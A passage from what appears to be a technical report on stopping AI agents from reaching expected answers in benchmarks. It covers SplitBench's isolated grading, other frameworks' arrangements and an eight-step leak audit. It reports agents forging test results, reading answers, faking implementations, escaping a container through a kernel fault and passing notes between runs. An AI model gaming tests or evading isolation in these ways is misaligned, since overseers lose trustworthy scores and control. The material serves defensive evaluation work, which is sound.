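The third arrangement runs the tests in a separate verifier container. Harbor (2026) added this option in May 2026. The task author lists the files that the verifier needs, such as `/tmp/answer.json`, and Harbor copies only those out of the agent's container, so leftover processes and altered system programs stay behind. This is enough when the agent's result is a file that the verifier only has to read. But if the result is a program, the verifier has to run it, and the program can then read any tests and expected answers in the verifier container.

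DeepSWE uses Harbor's separate verifier, but it applies the agent's changes there before testing, so any file the agent added is present when the tests run. The SWE-bench harness also applies the agent's changes before running the project's tests. Houlamy and colleagues found that it does this in a fresh container but decides whether the bug is fixed from the log that the tests print. The harness's developers note in the code that a submission could print lines that look like passed tests. The harness catches this only if the test command also ends with an error.

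An experiment by Zeng and colleagues, cited by Houlamy and colleagues, suggests that a verifier can remain vulnerable even in a separate container. Zeng's team moved the verifier for a set of Terminal-Bench tasks into its own container with a clean image and repeatedly hardened it against attack. The strongest attacker that could read the verifier's code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed the Rewardkit Worker, which combines the second and third arrangements. It runs the submitted code inside the verifier container, under an account with few rights. File permissions keep that account from reading the expected answers, but the answers remain in the container. Each task's author also has to choose to use the Worker.

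The fourth arrangement keeps the expected answers out of every environment that runs the agent's code. The agent's program receives an input and returns an output, which the evaluator compares with the expected answer outside that environment. SplitBench does this for every task that requires running the agent's code, while MirrorCode does it for one kind of task, in which agents rebuild programs from their behaviour.

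| Arrangement | Used by | What the agent can read while working | What its program can read during scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in the agent's container | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Lancer | No tests, if they arrive after it stops | Tests and expected answers |
| Separation by user account | METR Task Standard | Files open to its account | Files open to the account it runs under |
| Separate verifier container | DeepSWE, SWE-bench | No tests | Tests and any expected answers in them |
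| Answers held outside | SplitBench, MirrorCode | No tests | Test inputs only |

Inspect doesn't fit in one row because the arrangement depends on the scorer, the function that produces the score. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* says a scorer receives the state of the run and the target answer. It runs in the main evaluation process, outside the agent's container, so a scorer that only compares the agent's final answer with the target never exposes the target. But Houlamy and colleagues point out that a scorer that has to run the agent's code typically does so in the container where the agent worked. The agent's code can then read any expected values the scorer sends there with the tests.

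An Inspect author can avoid this by splitting the evaluation in two. UK AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design* does so for a benchmark in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers. The first half ends by exporting the agent's work as an archive. The second half unpacks the archive, runs the agent's reproduction script and has an AI model grade the result.

Houlamy and colleagues compare the frameworks and conclude that only SplitBench prevents three kinds of attack by design: forged test results, interference between test cases, and output crafted to attack the grader. They are rating their own system, but the manuals for Inspect, Harbor and the METR Task Standard support their account of where each framework runs its tests.

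### SplitBench step by step

Houlamy and colleagues illustrate SplitBench with the DeepSWE task in which an agent extends a scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` gives "ace". The language is called ABS, and its interpreter is a program written in Go. The original test file contains the inputs, the expected values and the code that compares them, and it runs in the same environment as the agent's interpreter. SplitBench pulls these apart in seven steps:

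1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own container. It can try any expression it likes but gets no feedback from the evaluator.
2. After the container stops, SplitBench compares its files with the original project and collects the ones that changed.
3. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a clean copy of the project and builds the new interpreter.
4. In a fresh container, a small program called the adapter receives a list of inputs, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, and runs each one through the interpreter. The list contains no expected values.
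5. The adapter returns whatever came out, such as the string "ace" or an error message.
6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the right format and isn't too large.
7. A trusted program outside the container compares the returned string with the "ace" in its hidden data and decides whether the agent passes.

Houlamy and colleagues call this trusted program the Oracle. Other benchmark authors, including Bercovich, use "oracle" to mean the reference solution instead.

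In the second step, SplitBench collects files only from the directories that the task declares as the agent's workplace. For ABS, it collects the interpreter's source code but not its test files or compiled files, so any changes the agent made to the tests are left out. The program that collects the files has to read material the agent controls, so SplitBench runs it in a container with no network and checks its output. Taking over this container would not help the agent, because it could only submit files that it could have written anyway.

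The agent's interpreter must receive the test inputs in the fourth step, but it can't leak them because the agent has stopped, the container has no network access, and SplitBench destroys the container afterwards.

The interpreter could also take over the adapter, because both run in the same container. It could then report that every test had passed, but the Oracle checks only the returned values. To pass, the interpreter would have to return "ace" for an expression it had just received for the first time. If the tests cover the feature well, an agent can hardly write a program that does this without building the feature.

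The check in the sixth step protects the Oracle from the data it receives. In an early version of one converted task, the Oracle read a number from the agent's output and reserved that much memory, so an agent could have used up the machine's memory by reporting a huge number. The reviewers found the fault, and SplitBench now limits the memory of every Oracle.

The complete ABS conversion covers 12 original tests with 109 inputs. The adapter takes about 300 lines of code and the Oracle 259, which is a lot for a person to write for one task.

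Some tasks need fewer steps. In Terminal-Bench's chess-best-move task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. SplitBench skips the third, fourth and fifth steps because there is no program to run. It collects the file, and the Oracle compares the moves with the expected ones.

### Fresh containers, seeds and network access

SplitBench runs each test case in a new container so that one case can't affect another. In Terminal-Bench's polyglot-c-py task, for example, the agent has to write a file that runs as both Python and C. The original tests run the Python code first and then the compiled C program in the same container, so the Python code can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. With a separate container for each test, the replacement never reaches the C test.

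SplitBench builds each program once, before any test input arrives, and starts every case from a copy of the result, because rebuilding for each case would be slow. The ABS task has only four cases for its 109 inputs, because SplitBench keeps together the tests that the original benchmark ran together. Inputs within a case share a container, so the interpreter could still carry information from one input to the next.

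Some original tests use random inputs. The Oracle generates these from a secret seed that the operator chooses for each run, so an agent that has read the Oracle's code still can't predict them.

Each task also lists the web domains that its agent may contact. The agent's container has at most two routes out. A proxy passes requests to the listed domains, and a relay passes requests to the company that hosts the AI model. The relay adds the account's credentials, so the agent never holds a key that it could use elsewhere. By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model to generate text. This blocks the company's web search and its file storage, where one run could leave a solution for the next.

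Inspect's network defaults are strict too, but an author can lose them without noticing. Inspect turns the network off when it writes the container's configuration. If the author supplies a configuration, perhaps only to set a memory limit, it replaces Inspect's completely. Docker, the software that runs the containers, then allows outgoing internet connections unless the author turns them off. Inspect's `web_search()` tool works even with the network off because it runs outside the container.

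The same setting can also work differently on different systems. Hawk, a platform that METR uses to run Inspect evaluations, can create containers through several providers, each with its own network rules. METR tells users to verify a provider's isolation before relying on it.

### Why the grading code can be public

In SplitBench, only the seed and the hidden data have to stay secret. The adapter, the Oracle's code and SplitBench itself can all be public. Cryptographers follow the same principle when they design a cipher to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

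To make this possible, the Oracle's author puts every expected value in a data file and none in the code. In the order-report task, `compare.py` could be public because someone who read it would learn that each monthly total has to match the one in `case_17.json`, but not what the total is.

The principle fails if the data are also public. The original tests for Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE are online, so an agent could remember the answers from its training data or look them up on a site the task allows. Holding "ace" outside the container doesn't help against an agent that already has all 109 answers. Houlamy and colleagues conclude that if a benchmark needs protection against this, its test inputs must stay unpublished.

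An agent may also be able to work out an expected answer from the grading code and the task statement. This is more likely when a test has few possible results. For example, if the Oracle checks only whether a program accepts or rejects an input, and the task statement says which inputs the program should reject, the agent can work out the expected answer without seeing it.

### Converting existing benchmarks

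Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. For each task, one AI agent rewrote the grading while keeping the original instructions, test cases and checks. A second agent then looked for ways to break the new version. They converted 180 tasks:

| Outcome | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Converted | 68 | 112 |
| Needs special privileges or system directories | 5 | 0 |
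| Result is a running process | 3 | 0 |
| Result lies outside any directory SplitBench can collect from | 2 | 0 |
| Has a speed target | 4 | 0 |
| Other reasons, such as the size of the task | 7 | 1 |

All of DeepSWE's tasks ask for changes to a software project, and all but one converted. Terminal-Bench's tasks are more varied, and about a quarter of them did not convert. A team converting its own benchmark should therefore check what its tasks ask for before expecting the overall rate of 89%.

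The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at the public prices of Anthropic's models. The total was about $3,000, an average of nearly $17 per conversion, so some conversions cost far more than the median. These figures leave out the coordinating agents and the repairs made after the team changed its rules. The second agent asked for corrections to 173 of the 180 conversions and found at least one security problem in 67, so a single agent would not have been enough.

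Houlamy and colleagues then checked whether the converted tasks gave the same verdicts as the originals. Two agents, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, attempted every task under both systems, and each system graded a copy of the same files. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%.

SplitBench and the original grader disagreed in 18 cases, and SplitBench was arguably right in most of them. In five, the original tests had crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. In 12, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that didn't work. The original grader used those files, while SplitBench used the original tests. In the last case, the program behaved differently each time it ran.

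The comparison leaves out seven submissions that SplitBench wrongly refused because they contained links between files, which the conversions should have accepted. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the agreement only to 98.2%. But the two graders use the same tests, so they can agree on a wrong verdict where those tests are weak.

In 87 of the DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench accepts the regression test results that the project's own test software reports instead of checking every value itself. Regression tests check that the program's existing features still work. Some of these tasks have thousands of them, and converting each one would have taken a lot of work. An agent could forge the results to hide that it had broken an existing feature, but it would still have to pass the tests of the new feature.

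### Attacking the converted tasks

Houlamy and colleagues next asked an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each converted task without solving it. The agent tried each task twice, once with only a description of SplitBench and once with full knowledge of the grading code but not the hidden data. Anthropic's safeguards stopped some attempts, usually before the agent had built anything.

| Result | Description only | Full knowledge |
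|---|---:|---:|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |

With full knowledge, the agent passed in 42 of its 168 completed attempts (25%), and 33 of those passes depended on weak original tests. One such test, for a program that draws a picture, compared the result with the correct picture but accepted a single pixel instead of the whole drawing. In polyglot-c-py, the tests use only three fixed inputs, so a table of three answers was enough. Separate containers stop the Python side from altering the C side, but such a table would still pass.

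The original graders accepted 40 of the 47 submissions that had exploited weak tests. They rejected the other seven for unrelated reasons, such as a missing server that the copied files couldn't include. The weaknesses therefore came from the original tests, which SplitBench reused.

The table also bears on whether to publish grading code. The agent found more than twice as many weak tests when it could read the code, and in 20 of the 34 tasks with such weaknesses, it found them only when it had full knowledge. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the agent made only one attempt at each level of knowledge and the safeguards stopped more of its attempts when it knew less. Still, the code probably helped it find gaps in the tests. Publishing the code doesn't break the separation between the agent and the answers, but it makes good tests more important.

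The three faked implementations exploited a different weakness. The adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, which lets the code interfere with the adapter. One task asked for a way to calculate rolling statistics, such as a moving average, in the data library narwhals. The agent's code passed the calculations to pandas, a library that already supported them. The results were correct, and the Oracle can't detect how a program produced them. A ban on pandas would block this shortcut, but the author would have to think of it in advance.

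The agent never passed by exploiting a flaw in SplitBench, which is encouraging, but it hardly tested the barriers around the grading, though it tested the grading itself thoroughly. Houlamy and colleagues told it not to escape its container, attack the relay or proxy, or try to gain administrator rights, because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. They reviewed the relay, the proxy and the container settings themselves.

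The AI agents also wrote 429 attacks during the conversions. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because a conversion counted as finished only when SplitBench rejected every attack written for it. The 230 is more informative, because it shows how vulnerable the original graders were.

### What this separation can't cover

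SplitBench can't check whether the agent's program meets a speed target, because the program controls everything inside its container, including any clock. For the order-report task, SplitBench could check that the tool's report for case 17 was correct but not that the tool took 50 seconds. The operator would have to add a clock outside the container, as *HPCAgent-Bench* does.

A server that the agent leaves running is also a problem, because it is more than files and stops when its container stops. Harbor's separate verifier has the same limit, since it copies files but not processes.

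Harbor offers a partial solution called a sidecar, a second container that runs next to the agent's. For example, if a task asks the agent to change records in a database, the database could run in a sidecar. Harbor stops the agent's container and then collects the evidence directly from the sidecar, through a channel that the agent's container can't write to. But the agent could still use the database while working, so the task author shouldn't store expected answers there.

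Public answers are harder to deal with. SplitBench can't distinguish results an agent worked out from results it remembered, and 12 of the 64 passes in the attack experiment relied only on public answers. Collider-Bench has the same problem because its tasks come from published papers. Faroughy and colleagues use an AI judge to check where an agent's numbers came from. The judge labels a result "fabricated" if it can't trace the values to a complete simulation, but it doesn't change the numerical score.

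A list of allowed websites doesn't solve this either, because it controls where the agent connects but not what it does there. Houlamy and colleagues suggest a proxy that inspects each request, but the proxy would have to decrypt the agent's traffic.

All four arrangements depend on the software that isolates the agent. Docker containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine they run on. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents used a publicly known fault in the Linux kernel to act outside a container and gain administrator rights on the host. Such an attack would expose SplitBench's hidden data, because its Oracle runs on the host. Installing security updates would have closed the fault, but Inspect leaves those updates to the operator. Small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, would be a stronger barrier, and Houlamy and colleagues say that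 SplitBench could use them without changing its design.

Better isolation doesn't help if the operator puts the answers in the same environment as the agent. If `case_17.json` is there, the agent's tool can read it as easily in a virtual machine as in a Docker container.

### An answer in the wrong file

The AI agents that converted the tasks had a clear rule to put every expected value in the hidden data, and the reviewing agents had the same rule on their checklist. In chess-best-move, the converting agent still left the expected answer in a comment in the Oracle's code, and the review missed it. The attacking agent read the comment and passed. The containers and the proxy worked correctly, but they couldn't protect an answer in a file that SplitBench treats as public.

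Another task asked the agent to recover lost work in a Git project and merge it. The attacking agent found the two finished files in a folder left in the image and copied them. Houlamy and colleagues classify this as a weak test because it checked only the files' contents. It is also an ordinary leak. SplitBench starts from the original image, so it has the same leak.

Sometimes the material left behind is a tool. In two DeepSWE tasks, the agent had to add features to interpreters for Go. It wrote code that sent the test programs to the real Go compiler, which was in the container. Building the interpreter requires the compiler, but running the tests may not, so the task's author could try removing the compiler after the build and before the tests.

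Other frameworks allow the same sort of mistake. Inspect can create several containers for a hacking exercise, including one for the agent and one for the machine it must break into. An author puts the secret string on the second machine by naming the file `victim:flag.txt`. If the author omits the `victim:` prefix, Inspect puts the file in the default container, which is normally the agent's.

Inspect also blocks configurations that let a container write to the operator's files. One reason is that an agent could plant a link that makes a later run expose files the operator never meant to share. An author can still share a folder as read-only, but sharing `order-report-private/` this way would let the agent read all forty expected reports.

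Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review each conversion before use unless the benchmark also goes through a campaign of attacks like theirs. They believe a careful reader would have noticed the comment. For the order-report task, such a reader would check `compare.py`, `run_case.py`, the README and both container images for the expected monthly totals.

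## How can the separation be checked before agents are scored?

Someone who reads the task's files carefully may notice an expected answer in a comment, but the agent also receives material from the image, the harness and the network. An operator can check that material only by starting the task and inspecting what reaches the agent.

Two published checklists list many of the things to look for. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, compiled a list of 30 questions and built an automated auditor called BenchJack. The following procedure combines their checks for leaks with other benchmark authors' practices:

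1. List every file, service and secret, and decide who may see each one.
2. Start the real environment and list what the agent's account can read.
3. Search the environment for copies of private material.
4. Record the full prompt that the harness assembles.
5. Test the network policy.
6. Run the task twice and look for residue.
7. Submit nothing, then submit the reference solution.
8. Let an adversarial agent look for leaks in an authorised test.

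The findings described below for the order-report task are invented, like the task itself.

### Listing what exists and what the agent can read

In step 1, the operator assigns every item to one of three classes: public, present only during tests, or never released.

| Item | Class |
|---|---|
| README, `src/`, `samples/` | Public |
| `run_case.py` and the 40 input files | Tests only |
| `expected/`, `reference/`, `compare.py` | Never released |
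| Case generator and its seed | Never released |
| Package cache | Public |
| Key for the AI model service | Never released |
| Log of past results | Not yet assigned |

The check finds a problem with the log, where `compare.py` writes the expected total next to the agent's whenever a report is wrong. Nobody had thought of the log as part of the task, and it is on a storage server that the harness also uses for the agent's files. The operator moves the log to an account that only the evaluator can open.

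An inventory includes only what its author remembers, so step 2 starts from the container instead. The operator launches the task with the same harness and image as a scored run, pauses it before the agent's first action, and lists what the agent's account can read:

- files in every directory, including those outside the workspace
- mounts, which are folders of the host machine that appear inside the container
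- environment variables, which are named settings that programs in the container can read
- every object in Git's database, including commits that no branch leads to
- every host that answers a connection

The operator should inspect the built image as well as the instructions for building it, as Houlamy and colleagues told their reviewing agents to do.

In the order-report task, the list includes a variable called `CASE_SEED`. The build script used this seed to generate the forty hidden cases and left it in the image. An agent that also had the generator's code could recreate all forty. The operator removes the variable and generates new cases from a new seed, because older copies of the image still contain the old seed.

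The list can be incomplete if one of the agent's tools runs under a different account, so the operator should repeat the check through every tool. A service may also start during a run, which is a reason to make the list again at the end of a trial run.

### Searching for copies

A list of several thousand file names doesn't show whether any of the files contains an answer, so in step 3 the operator searches the files' contents in three ways.

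A canary string is a unique random text that the operator places in a private file, so that finding it elsewhere reveals a leak. Each private file should have its own canary, so that a match also shows which file the material came from. Extra text could break an input file such as `orders.csv`, so for those the operator instead uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. An exact copy has the same hash even under another name, but changing a single character produces a different one. The third search is for distinctive lines of the reference solution, such as an unusual error message.

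Suppose searches for canaries and hashes find nothing, but a file of Python bytecode contains an error message from the reference solution. The author had tested the solution in this image and later deleted the source, but the compiled file remained. The searches missed it because the canary was in a comment, which Python discards during compilation, and the compiled file has a different hash from the source. The operator rebuilds the image from a copy that never held the solution and puts the canary in a named variable, which survives compilation.

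The operator should copy the container's files to a separate machine and search them there. Otherwise, the list of canaries and distinctive lines could remain in the image. The search has to unpack archives, since compressed text doesn't match the list. To test the search, the operator can put a private file into a throwaway copy of the image and check that the search finds it.

None of these searches can catch an answer that someone has paraphrased or that an agent can derive from public material. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, made its hidden test sets by splitting Kaggle's public data with a fixed random seed, so anyone could repeat the split and recover the answers. BenchJack obtained perfect scores this way on 74 of 75 competitions.

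Wang and colleagues then had an AI agent repair the benchmark. It removed the private answers from the tested agent's container, and the new version used a fresh seed for every split. BenchJack still succeeded on 74 competitions by matching the test rows to the public data and looking up their answers. Wang and colleagues recommend anonymising the row identifiers, but BenchJack matched some rows by their contents, so new identifiers alone would not be enough. The operator would need unpublished data or a network policy that reliably keeps the agent away from the public copy.

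### Recording the prompt and testing the network

Step 4 records the whole prompt, not just the task statement, because ForgeCode's harness loaded answers from instruction files. The best place to record it is where requests leave for the AI model service, after the harness has made its last additions. SplitBench's relay records every request there. The operator needs all the requests from a trial run because a harness can add retrieved documents or notes from memory at any point.

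For the order-report task, the recorded prompt includes an `AGENTS.md` file that the author wrote for a coding assistant while building the benchmark. The file includes the size of the largest test, two million rows, and recommends a method that passes it. The operator deletes the file and configures the harness to load only approved instruction files. Somebody has to read the prompt because a search for canaries would not have found this hint. Even a careful reader can miss text that the harness adds only in some situations, such as after an error.

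In step 5, the operator tries to connect from inside the agent's container to permitted and forbidden destinations. The forbidden ones should include GitHub, an ordinary website, the host machine and the other containers. SplitBench's proxy also rejects an allowed name that leads to an internal address and a connection that uses an allowed name to reach a different host, and an operator who relies on a proxy should test both cases. If the agent has a web search tool that runs outside the container, the operator has to test it separately.

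The order-report container reaches an ordinary website, although the operator believed the network was off. The configuration the operator supplied to enforce the 1 GB memory limit had removed the network block, which can happen in Inspect. The operator turns the network off in that configuration and repeats the test.

Besides testing connections, the operator should try to write to every permitted service, because a connection test doesn't show what an agent could do with a service it is allowed to reach. Houlamy and colleagues recount that, before the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents used a package mirror's shared credentials to build a message board and pass notes between runs. The network policy allowed the mirror, so a connection test would have found nothing wrong.

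### Looking for residue

For step 6, the operator writes a script that takes the agent's place in a first run. The script leaves a random marker everywhere the agent's account can write, including temporary folders, caches, permitted services and any memory the harness keeps. The operator then starts a second run and searches for the marker. It is worth repeating the test with two simultaneous runs, and after a crashed run, because clean-up code may work only when a run ends normally.

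In the order-report task, the marker appears in the package cache, which every run can write to. The operator makes the cache read-only.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes clearing old data and state before each task. Zhu and colleagues cite a fault in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast routines for graphics processors. The correct answers remained in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Searching the files would not have revealed this, so the operator has to consider every kind of storage that two runs share.

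### Submitting nothing, then the reference solution

Step 7 tests the evaluator. A submission that does no work should score zero on every task, but it doesn't always. The benchmark τ-bench includes tasks where the agent should refuse a request that an airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses also passed these tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that it succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

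An agent that does nothing in the order-report task can submit either an empty folder or the original tool unchanged. The empty folder scores zero, as it should. But six of the forty cases contain no repeated order numbers, so the original tool gets them right. On one of them, it takes 98 seconds by chance instead of the baseline's 100, and scores 1 − 98/100 = 0.02. The operator changes the evaluator to ignore speed differences within the normal variation between timings.

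The reference solution must then pass all forty cases. Houlamy and colleagues found that the reference solutions for two of 202 tasks failed the benchmark's tests. The operator should run the solution under the agent's account, with only the material an agent would have. If the solution needs a private file, the task may be impossible without a leak.

A reference solution can also contain private knowledge without reading a private file. Bercovich warns against solutions that write down an answer the author already knew. He wants the solution to include the steps an agent would take to investigate the problem, such as running commands that reveal the fault before repairing it.

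After the reference solution has passed, the operator should submit the empty folder again. If it now scores above zero, the evaluator is reading reports that the reference solution left behind.

These submissions test only the extremes. Houlamy and colleagues also tried plausible wrong programs, which they call mutants, to check that a converted task gave the same verdicts as the original. For the order-report task, the mutants could use the shortcuts that the hidden cases are meant to expose, and all of them should fail.

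Correct programs should pass even if they work differently from the reference solution. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent repair KernelBench's evaluator and accepted each repair if the reference solution still passed. The repairs also blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and this went unnoticed because the reference solution didn't load code that way.

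### An authorised attack

In step 8, the operator asks an AI agent to pass the task without solving it. Bercovich calls this a "please hack" run and has automated it for every proposed change to Terminal-Bench. He also suggests adding descriptions of the tests to the prompt to see whether agents do better than expected.

The attacker needs clear instructions. Houlamy and colleagues told their attacker that the test was authorised, that an honest solution would count as a failed attack, and that it should stop and report if it found no way to pass. They also listed the systems it must not attack, and asked it to leave its changes in place and describe what it had tried. An operator should also get permission for every system the attacker can reach and block its access to any others.

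In the order-report task, the attacker notices that the README illustrates the report format with twelve monthly totals. The author had copied them from the expected totals for case 9. The search in step 3 missed them because the private file stores the totals in whole cents, while the README shows them with currency signs and decimal points. The operator replaces both the example, using a report on a visible sample, and case 9.

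As in the attacks on SplitBench, an attacker that can read the evaluator's code may find faults that others miss. Zhong and colleagues describe a flaw in how one KernelBench task calculated the speedup. Attackers without access to the code never found it in 49 attempts, while attackers with access exploited it twice. An operator should try both kinds of attack, since an attack without the code is closer to a real run and an attack with it is more thorough.

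A failed attack shows only that one agent found no way through with the time and instructions it had. If the attacking model's own safeguards stop it, as they stopped some of the attacks on SplitBench, the attempt shows nothing about the benchmark.

The audit applies only to the task, image and harness that the operator tested. A new harness version may load more files, and rebuilding an image can bring back deleted history, as it did for SWE-PolyBench. The operator should record the image's hash and the harness version with the results, and repeat the audit whenever the task, image or harness changes. A script can do most of steps 2 to 7, but a person still has to read the prompt.

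### BenchJack's eight kinds of flaw

BenchJack automates a similar audit. An AI coding agent studies how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then looks for eight classes of flaw that Wang and colleagues identified from earlier incidents:

| Flaw class | What it means | Checklist category |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment | Isolation |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | Isolation |
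| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs text from the agent as code | Input handling |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer can give instructions to an AI judge | AI judges |
| Weak string matching | The evaluator accepts answers too loosely | Scoring |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The evaluator can give credit without checking the work | Evaluation logic |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator accepts results that the agent could have forged | Isolation |
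| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | Permissions |

The accompanying Agent-Eval Checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions: six on isolation, four on input handling, five on AI judges, five on scoring, three on evaluation logic, five on permissions and two on adversarial testing. The questions most relevant to leaks are whether the agent's file system contains reference answers or grading criteria, and whether the agent can contact only the hosts its task needs. The checklist also includes the test with an empty submission.

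"Answers shipped with the test" means that the agent can reach the reference answers from its environment, through a local file or a public web address. Warning signs include an answer field in a configuration file that the agent can open, an answer file in the same image, and a test set whose answers are already public. Wang and colleagues found this flaw in five of the ten benchmarks they audited.

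In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, the agent's browser could open files on the computer it was running on, including the configuration files with the reference answers. NetArena, a benchmark of network management, had published 5,000 questions with their answers in its code repository. WebArena's operator can fix the problem by restricting the browser, but NetArena's answers are already public.

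After searching for flaws, BenchJack writes a program that tries to score as highly as possible without solving any tasks. The program must run the benchmark in the official way, without altering it beforehand, and use only information and actions available to an agent during an evaluation. This tests whether the flaws can be exploited, because a flaw that looks serious in the code may be impossible to exploit.

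BenchJack reported 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks and exploited all ten. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks, and on the tenth, AgentBench, it passed 300 of 903 tasks. The scores are stronger evidence than the number of flaws, because the AI auditor counted the flaws itself. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark, so one flaw in shared code could matter more than dozens in individual tasks.

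### Why some patches fail

Wang and colleagues had a second AI agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones:

| Benchmark | Tasks passed without solving them, before | After one round of patches |
|---|---:|---:|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
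| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |

FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, shows why a shared environment is hard to patch. The agent and the evaluator take turns in the same container, where the agent has administrator rights. A patch added a clean-up script that runs before scoring, but the script relies on programs in the container that the agent may already have replaced. In some tasks, the scoring process also stopped before the clean-up began. Another check in the script would not solve the problem, because it would also depend on things the agent can change.

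Renaming or locking the folder of expected outputs can fail for the same reason. Wang and colleagues conclude that "a code-only patch cannot move the trust boundary back into place", so the operator has to move the evaluation, or at least the answers, out of the agent's reach.

Patching worked better on benchmarks that already had stronger isolation and stricter handling of the agent's output. After up to three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks remained exploitable on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld at all. Wang and colleagues describe this as a fall from nearly 100%, although AgentBench started at about 33%.

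Zhong and colleagues report more encouraging results for a benchmark with weak isolation. One agent attacks the evaluator, a second repairs it, and they accept the repair only if an honest solution passes. On KernelBench, this reduced the success rate of published exploits from 62% to zero. The KernelBench tasks they repaired all use the same evaluator, so a repair found on one could protect the rest. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where most tests are specific to the task, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. Patching can therefore stop known attacks in a shared environment, but it offers less assurance against new ones than keeping the answers outside it.

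### What these audits say about real agents

An audit shows what an agent could do, but not how often agents do it. The largest survey of possible shortcuts, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,860 tasks from five terminal-agent benchmarks. The researchers added instructions to each prompt to look for ways of passing without doing the intended work, and ran more than 40,000 trials. After further trials on the 395 most suspicious tasks, they confirmed that agents could game 331, or 18% of the full set. The rate ranged from 13% to 24% across benchmarks.

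Zhong and colleagues later revised the count of vulnerable tasks to 323, or 16% of their total of 1,968. That total appears to count 108 tasks twice because they belong to more than one benchmark. Without the duplicates, the share is 17%.

Most of these shortcuts didn't need leaked information. The agent read the evaluator's code or the answers in 529 (15%) of the 3,632 runs where it gamed a task. Programs that passed the tests without doing any real work were far more common, so an operator who fixed every leak would still have to repair most of these tasks.

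The survey can't show how often agents would cheat in a normal evaluation, because its prompt asked them to cheat. Even with that prompt, Opus 4.6 cheated in only 45% of its second-stage runs on tasks that agents could game, and it solved the task honestly in another 42%. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69% and solved the task honestly in only 2%. BenchJack is even further from a normal evaluation, since it studies the benchmark's code before writing its exploit.

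In the simple model of inflation introduced earlier, an audit can estimate *e*, the share of tasks with a leak, but not *u*, the share of those tasks in which the agent uses the leak. If 15% of tasks have a leak and the agent can solve half of all tasks unaided, the leaks may add between 0 and 7.5 points to its score.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two known leaks, a hidden solution and readable tests, to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 so that researchers can measure which agents take such shortcuts and how often. It detects only the use of these planted leaks, and agents may behave differently when a leak is harder to find. An operator has to examine the records of agents' runs to find out whether they exploited an accidental leak.

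## How can run records show whether an agent used leaked material?

An agent's score often doesn't show whether it used a leak. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Terminal-Bench 3 in which an agent must work out which records in a telecom dataset belong together. In one run, the agent wrote a program that matched the records using the supplied files. In another, it found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both runs earned the same score, so an auditor can tell them apart only with a record of what the agent did.

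### Which records to keep

Suppose a copy of `case_17.json` has leaked into the order-report container. To find out whether it affected a run, the operator needs these records:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with every instruction file and retrieved document | Whether the harness gave the agent the expected report |
| Tool calls and their results | Which commands the agent ran and what it saw |
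| Files read | Whether the agent or one of its scripts opened `case_17.json` |
| Network requests | Which sites the agent contacted and what it downloaded |
| Submitted files, with their hashes | Whether the tool contains the expected totals |
| The grader's input, output and decision | Whether the tool earned points on case 17 |

A log of tool calls can't replace a list of the files read. If the agent runs a script that opens every file in a folder, the log may show only the script's name.

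In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend logging the grader's input, scoring criteria and decision along with the submission. They warn that an agent's instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the harness and partly from the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. Saving each request when the harness sends it is easier than reconstructing it later.

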